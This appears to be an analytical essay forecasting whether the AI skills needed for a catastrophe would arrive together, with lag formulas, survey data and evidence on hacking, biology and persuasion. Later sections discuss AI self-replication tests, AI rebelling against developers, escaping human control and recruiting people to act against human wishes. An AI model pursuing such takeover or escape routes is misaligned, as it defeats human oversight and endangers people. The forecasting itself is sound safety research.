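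The bell curve is a convenient approximation, because it is symmetric and a skill can arrive decades late but not decades before today. One alternative is an exponential distribution, in which a skill that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each month. With a standard deviation of four years, this raises the expected lag from 4.7 to 5.1 years for five independent skills, and from 10.0 to 16.7 years for a hundred.

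### When some thresholds are higher than others

A forecaster often does have reason to expect one skill later than the rest. If a single capability drives every skill, the time between any two arrivals is the difference between their difficulties divided by the speed of progress, v. In the same way,

last-skill lag = (highest difficulty − average difficulty) / v

This formula does not include correlation. All the skills depend on one number, so they are as closely linked as they can be, yet the lag can be any length. Doubling the speed of progress halves the lag.

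Suppose five hypothetical skills have difficulties of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 4.1 on the scale that Ho and colleagues used before Epoch AI rescaled it for its index. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on that scale. The average difficulty is 3.2, so the hardest skill is 0.9 units above it. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the lag between reaching the average difficulty and reaching the hardest skill would be 1.6 years. The 95% interval for the rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, so the lag could be from 1.3 to 2.0 years.

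The speed may already have almost doubled once. When Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend, the best fit was a rise from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. That rise would cut the lag in the example from 2.6 years to 1.3. But such breaks are hard to identify with confidence. The same method reported one 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data with no acceleration.

Uncertainty about the speed does not remove the lag either. If progress is half as fast as expected, every skill takes twice as long to arrive, and the lag doubles too. The dates are perfectly correlated, since they all depend on the same unknown speed. The earlier formula gives a lag of zero for perfectly correlated dates because it assumes that all the skills have the same expected date and standard deviation, which isn't true here.

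The expected dates may differ between skills, and each may be uncertain. Suppose a forecaster expects four skills in 2030 and a fifth in 2036, each with a standard deviation of four years. The average expected date is early 2031, so if every skill arrived on its expected date, the last would lag the average by 4.8 years. If the dates are independent, the expected lag is about 6.0 years, because one of the other four skills might arrive last. Raising the correlation to 0.9 reduces the lag to 4.8 years, and higher correlation can't reduce it further. When the skills shared an expected date, the same change in correlation cut the lag from 4.7 years to 1.5.

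Computer use also lagged behind other skills despite improving about as fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons on several kinds of task. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models could complete tasks that take people between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and this length was doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold difference is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

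Skills can also improve at different speeds, in which case each needs its own v. METR estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only 0.6 times a year. A skill that needs five more doublings would reach the required level in 20 months if each doubling took four months, but in more than eight years at Tesla's pace. When the skill furthest behind is also the slowest to improve, the lag grows with the level required.

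METR's figures are rough. Computer use was the only kind of task in the comparison with such short horizons, so it is unclear whether skills that lag this far behind usually catch up, improve at the same rate as others or stall. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools might fix those quickly, but inaccurate clicks would not necessarily explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models could read a web page's underlying code. METR also warns that people may tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, so the slowest skills could be missing from the data.

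In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If one skill's horizon is a thousand times shorter than another's, it needs about ten doublings to reach the other's current level. That would take a little over three years if the horizon doubled every four months, and nearly six years if it doubled every seven.

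### Correlations between models, over time and between dates

The correlation in the lag formula is between uncertain arrival dates. Most of the correlations that researchers report for AI skills are between models' scores, and a third kind concerns how skills improve over time. For coding and persuasion, for example, they answer different questions:

| Correlation | What varies | Question |
|---|---|---|
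| Between models | The model | Are models that are better at coding also better at persuasion? |
| Over time | The month or year | Does persuasion improve fastest when coding does? |
| Between arrival dates | How the future turns out | If coding arrives early, should we expect persuasion early too? |

Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 is between scores across models. With that value, the lag formula would give 2.4 years for five skills when s is four years, but the dates when AI acquires those skills may not correlate as strongly as the scores.

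Any two skills that are both improving will look closely correlated over time, even if they have nothing in common. It is more informative to check whether, for example, coding and persuasion improved faster than usual in the same years.

A correlation between arrival dates describes a forecaster's uncertainty, so it can't be read from a table of scores. A forecaster can estimate it by asking how far news about one skill should move the expected date of another. If both dates have the same standard deviation and the correlation c is 0.75, learning that coding arrived four years later than expected should make the expected date for persuasion three years later.

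The correlation between the dates when skills arrive can be very different from the correlation between skill scores across models. A worldwide shortage of computer chips would delay every skill, so the dates could be closely linked even if each model had different strengths. Scores could also correlate almost perfectly across models while nobody knew how persuasive a model had to be to do serious harm. The date for persuasion would then be uncertain for a reason unrelated to coding.

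An invented example shows how one might get from a correlation between models to one between dates. It has five skills with the same expected date and rests on these assumptions:

- Uncertainty about the general pace of AI progress moves all five dates together, with a standard deviation of three years.
- Uncertainty about the level required for each skill moves each date independently, with a standard deviation of two years.
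- Models released at the same time differ on each skill, with a standard deviation equal to half a year of progress. The correlation between models, r, is the share of this variance that all the skills have in common.
- The leading model's strengths and weaknesses are a random draw from those differences.
- All these influences are normal and independent of one another.

The variances are 9, 4 and 0.25, which add up to 13.25, so each date has a standard deviation of 3.6 years. The correlation between dates is the common share of that total:

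c = (9 + 0.25r) / 13.25

The lag depends only on what the skills do not have in common:

expected lag = √(4 + 0.25(1 − r)) × 1.16

| Correlation between models | Correlation between dates | Expected lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 2.40 |
| 0.73 | 0.69 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.33 |

Going from no correlation between models to perfect correlation shortens the lag by less than a month. The effect is small because competing models differ little compared with the uncertainty in the dates. Half a year of progress is, if anything, a high estimate of the differences between leading models. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress.

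The other assumptions affect the lag much more. If only half of the variance in the pace of progress is shared by all the skills and the rest is separate for each skill, c falls to 0.35 and the lag rises to 3.4 years (with r at 0.73). If researchers instead narrow the uncertainty about each required level from two years to one, c rises to 0.90 and the lag falls to 1.2 years.

The correlation between models could still matter indirectly if it reflects a single underlying ability that will keep the skills improving together. The example doesn't test this, because the shared pace of progress is one of its assumptions.

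### Davidson's gap between a fifth of tasks and all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means automating the tasks would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

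In this case, tasks differ in how much effective compute AI needs to perform them. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. As it rises over time, AI can perform more tasks. The time needed to reach a higher threshold is roughly the distance to it divided by the average speed at which effective compute grows.

Davidson's best guess for the distance is a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, but anything from one to eight seems plausible. The evidence for these estimates is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which comes to about five orders of magnitude. Language models also seemed likely to solve some benchmarks about four orders of magnitude before others. The relationship between brain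 size and ability in people and animals suggests only about two.

If human investment alone drives progress, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap takes eight years. A fuller economic model, in which AI takes over part of the work of improving AI, shortens the crossing to about five years with Davidson's preferred inputs. When Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Davidson's own median estimate, after adjusting for what the model leaves out, is three years.

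Because of this acceleration, models learn the hardest tasks when progress is fastest, so they cover a given distance in less time near the end than near the beginning. Davidson estimates that automation shortens the time needed to cover the whole distance by a factor of about 2.5. Dividing the remaining distance by today's speed would therefore overestimate the delay before the last skill if AI is about to speed up its own development.

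If the effective compute needed to automate every task is fixed, a wider gap can bring full automation sooner, because models can do a fifth of the tasks earlier and then help with research for longer. Evidence that the last skill is far harder than the others is therefore not by itself a reason to expect models to acquire it late.

Davidson's gap is usually longer than the lag for a handful of skills, because it covers every cognitive task and starts when AI can do only a fifth of them, whereas the last-skill lag starts from the average. If the difficulties of a thousand tasks followed a bell curve and progress had a constant speed, the lag for five tasks chosen at random would be roughly a little over a quarter of the time from 20% to 100%. That is about ten months if the gap takes three years.

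The skills required for a catastrophe would not be a random sample, though, and one of them could be among the hardest tasks. Davidson notes that the framework cannot predict when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or deception, although those dates may correlate with milestones it can predict.

### What expert surveys imply

Surveys of AI researchers usually imply much longer delays. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of automating 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Going from about a fifth of tasks to nearly all of them would thus take 50 years, compared with Davidson's three, and the last nine percentage points would take 25 of those 50 years. The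 difference is partly because the survey included physical work, which Davidson's cognitive tasks mostly leave out.

A larger survey dated many tasks separately. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI and combined the answers into one forecast per task. Most tasks had at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. These were the six latest:

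| Task | Years until even odds |
|---|---|
| Replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 |
| Installing the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

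If an outcome required all six, the lag would be nearly nine years, from an average of 18 years to a maximum of 27. That is far longer than the spread in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's projections, the latest of which was for mid-2028.

The mathematics dates look much too late. The survey's date for an AI solving a famous open problem without further human input was 2050, but by 2026 AI was helping to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. The order of the tasks is also doubtful, since forecasters expected machines to be able to wire a house five years before they could routinely prove publishable theorems. Forecasters who misjudge which skill is hardest can get the lag wrong even if their average date is about right.

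The wording of the questions also changes the dates greatly. Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, those two dates should be close together. On the question about tasks, the even-odds date was 17 years away for respondents who named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. A difference of a decade between two survey dates may therefore be weak evidence about the skills themselves.

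A more recent panel also forecast a long gap between an early milestone and the last one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The median date for artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100, was 2050. To meet the definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in a single occupation could delay it. The corresponding medians for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, were 2028 and 2047.

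The first of these milestones is arriving much sooner than the panel expected. While the survey was still running, METR measured an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, close to the panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach eight hours in less than six months. Unless the distant milestone also comes sooner, faster progress on software will lengthen the gap between the two.

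The panel's uncertainty also bears on the choice of s. The panel gives a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A bell curve with quartiles 26 years apart has a standard deviation of about 19 years. A forecaster who was as unsure about each of five skills as the panel is about general intelligence would expect a lag of about 11 years at a correlation of 0.75, compared with 2.3 years when s is four. This is only a rough guide, because general intelligence is itself a combination of many skills, but it shows that the lag in years depends on s as well as on the correlation.

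Surveys like that of Grace and colleagues do not measure the correlation between dates, because they ask about each task separately. Each respondent dated four tasks, but comparing whether people who expect one skill early also expect the others early would mostly separate optimists from pessimists. To estimate c, a survey would have to ask each person how much they would change their date for one skill if another arrived several years earlier than they expected.

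## Whether the skills needed for a catastrophe would arrive together

Accounts of AI catastrophe usually name some mixture of hacking, biology, persuasion, long-term planning and AI research. Nobody can measure how closely the arrival dates of these skills are correlated, partly because nobody knows what level of each would be dangerous. But evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that hacking has so far followed general capability closely, and persuasion much less so.

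### Hacking and long-term planning

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023, and its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes fast progress in both hacking and ordinary software work. In late 2023, the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later they succeeded at half, and one model had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. The success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40% by mid-2025.

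Cyber and software skills have also improved at similar rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability doubles every 4.7 months, compared with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. Leaving out any one model moves the cyber estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the true rates may be the same. Both estimates exclude Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did far better at cyber tasks than the trend predicted.

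Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence that hacking skill can come as a by-product of other skills. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index also rose above its trend with Mythos.

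Epoch AI's hacking index can show a sudden jump by one model, but not whether hacking has slowly pulled away from other skills over the years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes each field's index rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

AISI's cyber ranges test hacking and planning together. A range is a simulated company network in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. However, nobody was defending these networks, and the model started with access to them.

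Models can also plan long pieces of ordinary work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs. The best score in July 2026 was 56%. A model taking this test can check its progress against a fixed goal, which makes planning easier than it would be against people who respond to what the model does.

### Biology

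In 2022, models scored about 40% below biologists with doctorates on AISI's open-ended questions. By 2025, the best scored about 60% above them. Related skills came later. Models overtook experts at solving laboratory problems from written descriptions in mid-2024, but at solving them from photographs only in mid-2025, a lag that matches the weakness in vision that models show elsewhere. Models could find the components for a standard genetic engineering design but struggled to put the whole design together.

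AISI also compared non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol with others who had only the internet. The AI users had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable protocol. If one in five people would succeed with the internet alone, slightly more than half would succeed with AI. Writing a protocol is only one step in laboratory work, so this result does not show that AI can supply everything a novice lacks.

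### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political issues with 19 language models and 76,977 people in Britain. For every tenfold increase in training compute, the models moved opinions by a further 1.59 percentage points. The increase was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but only 0.32 points, and possibly zero, among models with their developers' own later training.

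Later training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Persuasive skill could therefore arrive earlier or later than expected from general capability, depending on what developers train for.

Differences between companies also suggest that persuasive skill does not closely follow academic skill. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least, although xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a very difficult academic exam. In the second experiment, on the minimum wage, Claude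 Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for Grok 4.

The ranking also depended on the instructions. With plain instructions, GPT-5's average effect across issues was 20.4 points and Claude's was 17.4. When Chen and colleagues told the models to rely on information, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 points and Claude's rose to 20.3. A test with a single prompt could easily misjudge when models become dangerously persuasive.

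*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* compares fifteen models on nine automated tests, in most of which a model has to persuade another model. Eight of the tests gave reliable scores. Their rank correlations with general capability, measured by one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions, vary enormously:

| Task | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
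| Winning agreement with a debatable opinion | 0.90 |
| Justifying one of two arguments | 0.65 |
| Persuading a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Making a text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Getting another model to say a codeword unawares | 0.58 |
| Overcoming resistance to a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Talking another model into donating money | −0.04 |
| Convincing another model of a false claim | −0.57 |

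The last figure is negative mainly because more capable models often decline to argue for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its answers. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A model can therefore be good at manipulation and still score low on these tests, and the correlation between manipulation ability and general capability is probably higher than the table suggests.

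### Different leaders in different fields

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) scored models on difficult professional tasks in eleven fields. GPT-6 Astra was clearly the best at AI research. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, and Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity.

Some of these differences come from safety filters rather than ability. Filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Kan and colleagues think weaker filters probably explain Gemini's lead in biology. The benchmark is also so hard that the best overall score was 12%, which leaves little room to compare models.

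Different models may be the first to reach the thresholds for different skills, so the skills could arrive at about the same time without any one model having them all. A catastrophe caused by one AI acting alone would require a single model with every skill. Such a model can't appear before the last skill arrives, and it will appear later if the first model to acquire that skill still lacks one of the others.

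### Solving alignment and rebelling

The same question arises about plans to have AI solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Joe Rogero argued in October 2025 that an AI able to solve alignment would also be able to rebel. In reply, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether those abilities have to go together.

If one general factor determines what a model can do, the dispute is about whether solving alignment is harder than rebelling. Researchers have worked on alignment for years without solving it, so a model might well become capable of rebellion first. Both tasks would also require some of the same skills, such as carrying out long plans and understanding how AI systems work.

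Rebellion also requires skills that research does not, and these may develop later. AISI tested models on simplified versions of the steps an AI would need to copy itself to other computers. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and much weaker at the later ones, so the overall success rate overstates their chance of completing the whole sequence.

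The phrase "solve alignment" also covers a wide range of work. A model that runs useful experiments for human researchers needs far less ability than one that solves the whole problem without them, and could more plausibly exist without being able to rebel. Rogero's claim is strongest for a model that solves the whole problem alone, and the tests of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about a system that advanced.

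### Whether unevenness makes a catastrophe less likely

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven AI may be unable to carry out complex plans across several fields without people to fill its gaps. They argue that such a system may be less likely to escape human control than a more even one. But they also warn that a model with superhuman skill in one field and little common sense could cause accidents or be misused. They call for research on how measures of unevenness relate to real risks.

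They also regard a rising floor as an early sign of danger. The floor is the general level of ability that a model's strongest skills exceed. They argue that a higher floor may make it easier for dangerous specialised skills to develop, and that complex harmful acts usually combine several abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge of a field.

The second reason is convincing if the floor is measured over only the skills a harmful act requires, since the act becomes possible when the last of those skills reaches its threshold. A floor measured over all skills is a poorer guide, because a model that miscounts objects in pictures would have a low floor even though that weakness may not matter for an attack on computers. The first reason is a prediction that researchers could test by checking whether models with higher floors later develop more dangerous strengths, but Morris and colleagues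 offer no data on it.

Some commentators expect greater unevenness to lower the overall chance of catastrophe. The usual objection is that an AI might need only one overwhelming skill, such as persuasion or hacking, to cause a catastrophe. In that case, unevenness would make the danger arrive sooner.

Whether uneven capabilities delay or hasten a catastrophe depends on how many skills it needs. If five skills have independent arrival dates with the same average and a standard deviation of four years, the last skill arrives on average 4.7 years after the average date and, by symmetry, the first arrives 4.7 years before it. More spread therefore delays a catastrophe that needs all five skills and hastens one that needs any single skill. If any three are enough, the catastrophe becomes possible when the third skill arrives, and the spread makes no difference to that date on average.

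Nobody has a reliable list of the skills a catastrophe would require, so it is hard to know whether they would arrive together. A skill that models lack may be unnecessary, and researchers may not be testing for one that is needed.

### When the missing skill arrives

A long wait for one missing skill could end abruptly. In the formula behind the Epoch index, a benchmark with slope α goes from a 10% to a 90% score while capability rises by

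2 × ln 9 / α

Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles follow a logistic curve with a slope of 0.21, so they rise from 10% to 90% over 21 points of general capability, or about 18 months at 14 points a year. The slope for the machine-learning problems in WeirdML is 0.08, so the same rise takes 55 points, or nearly four years. Steady progress in general capability can therefore look sudden on one task and gradual on another.

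Long tasks are especially likely to become possible suddenly. If a plan has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 97.7% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the plan from about 10% to 90%, although someone watching only the individual steps would see very little change.

The other skills keep improving until the last required one arrives. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 34-fold in two years. An AI that acquired the last skill after such a wait would be far better at hacking than a catastrophe requires, so the danger could be much greater than if all the skills had arrived at once.

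Software security provides a small real example. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. According to Epoch AI, models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, which brought a large improvement in exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability, in Anthropic's internal tests, to carry this work through to a complete attack.

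The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations then rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that spending may explain much of the increase, because Anthropic was giving defenders up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws.

The earlier period may have helped defenders. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one. Curl is a single, unusually well-maintained project, but it shows how people can use the time before the last skill arrives. This is also why Toner wants forecasters to study the order in which skills arrive.

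Such a period can also end without a new model. AISI had already tested one version of Mythos Preview before a later version completed both of the institute's cyber ranges. Someone who waited for the next major release before checking again would have missed the change.

### Whether AI research would close the gaps

If AI becomes good at AI research before it acquires the other skills needed for a catastrophe, it could help developers add them without being good at every part of the work. Morris and colleagues cite earlier research that found engineering to be a major bottleneck in machine learning. A model that codes well could therefore speed up progress even if it rarely produces good ideas, and one that schedules experiments well could get more out of the same computers.

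The parts that AI cannot speed up limit the overall gain. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If 60% of the work is engineering and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole project goes 2.2 times as fast, and a gap of two years shrinks to 11 months. Even infinitely fast engineering would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. If engineering were 30% of the work and the rest were slow experiments with people, the gap would shrink only to about 18 months.

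To make AI more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among another model's possible answers. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, about as much as a nearly 20-fold increase in training compute would. Work aimed directly at a missing skill might therefore add it quickly. But the predictor learned from more than 56,000 conversations with people, and faster coding would not speed up how people talk or change their minds.

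AI research could also be the last skill to arrive. The others would have had longer to improve by then, and AI research could quickly improve them further, so the wait for the full set of skills could end more abruptly. If AI research arrived early, it would tend to shorten the gaps before the remaining skills arrived.

### Tools and helpers

An AI does not have to possess every required skill itself. Let mᵢ be the model's level on skill i, hᵢ the level of the best tool, person or other model that can help it, and tᵢ the threshold. If the helpers can fully take over the work, the outcome becomes possible when

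max(mᵢ, hᵢ) ≥ tᵢ for every required skill i

Better tools have often improved a model's performance about as much as moving to the next generation of models. AISI found that the newest model with only basic software had not matched the previous generation's best agent on a set of programming tasks. The advantage from better software was greatest in late 2024 and has since shrunk. In hacking, two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its score by nearly ten percentage points. A model that seems to lack a skill in a basic test may therefore already be capable of it with better tools.

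A person who wants to cause harm can fill other gaps by doing the physical work, so the AI needs fewer skills than it would if it acted alone. AISI reports that novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that success was more likely among those who used the model more. But AISI gives no success rate for novices without AI in that study, and the people who used the model more may have been more determined.

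An AI acting against people's wishes would have more trouble finding help than a person who deliberately uses AI to cause harm. It might pay or persuade people to do what it cannot, but they could refuse, make mistakes or report it. The dependence on people that Morris and colleagues describe therefore protects better against an AI acting alone than against such a person.

If one model leads in biology and another in hacking, someone with access to both could use them together before any single model has both skills. The risk of this kind of misuse depends on the best available model for each skill, so differences between companies' models offer little protection.
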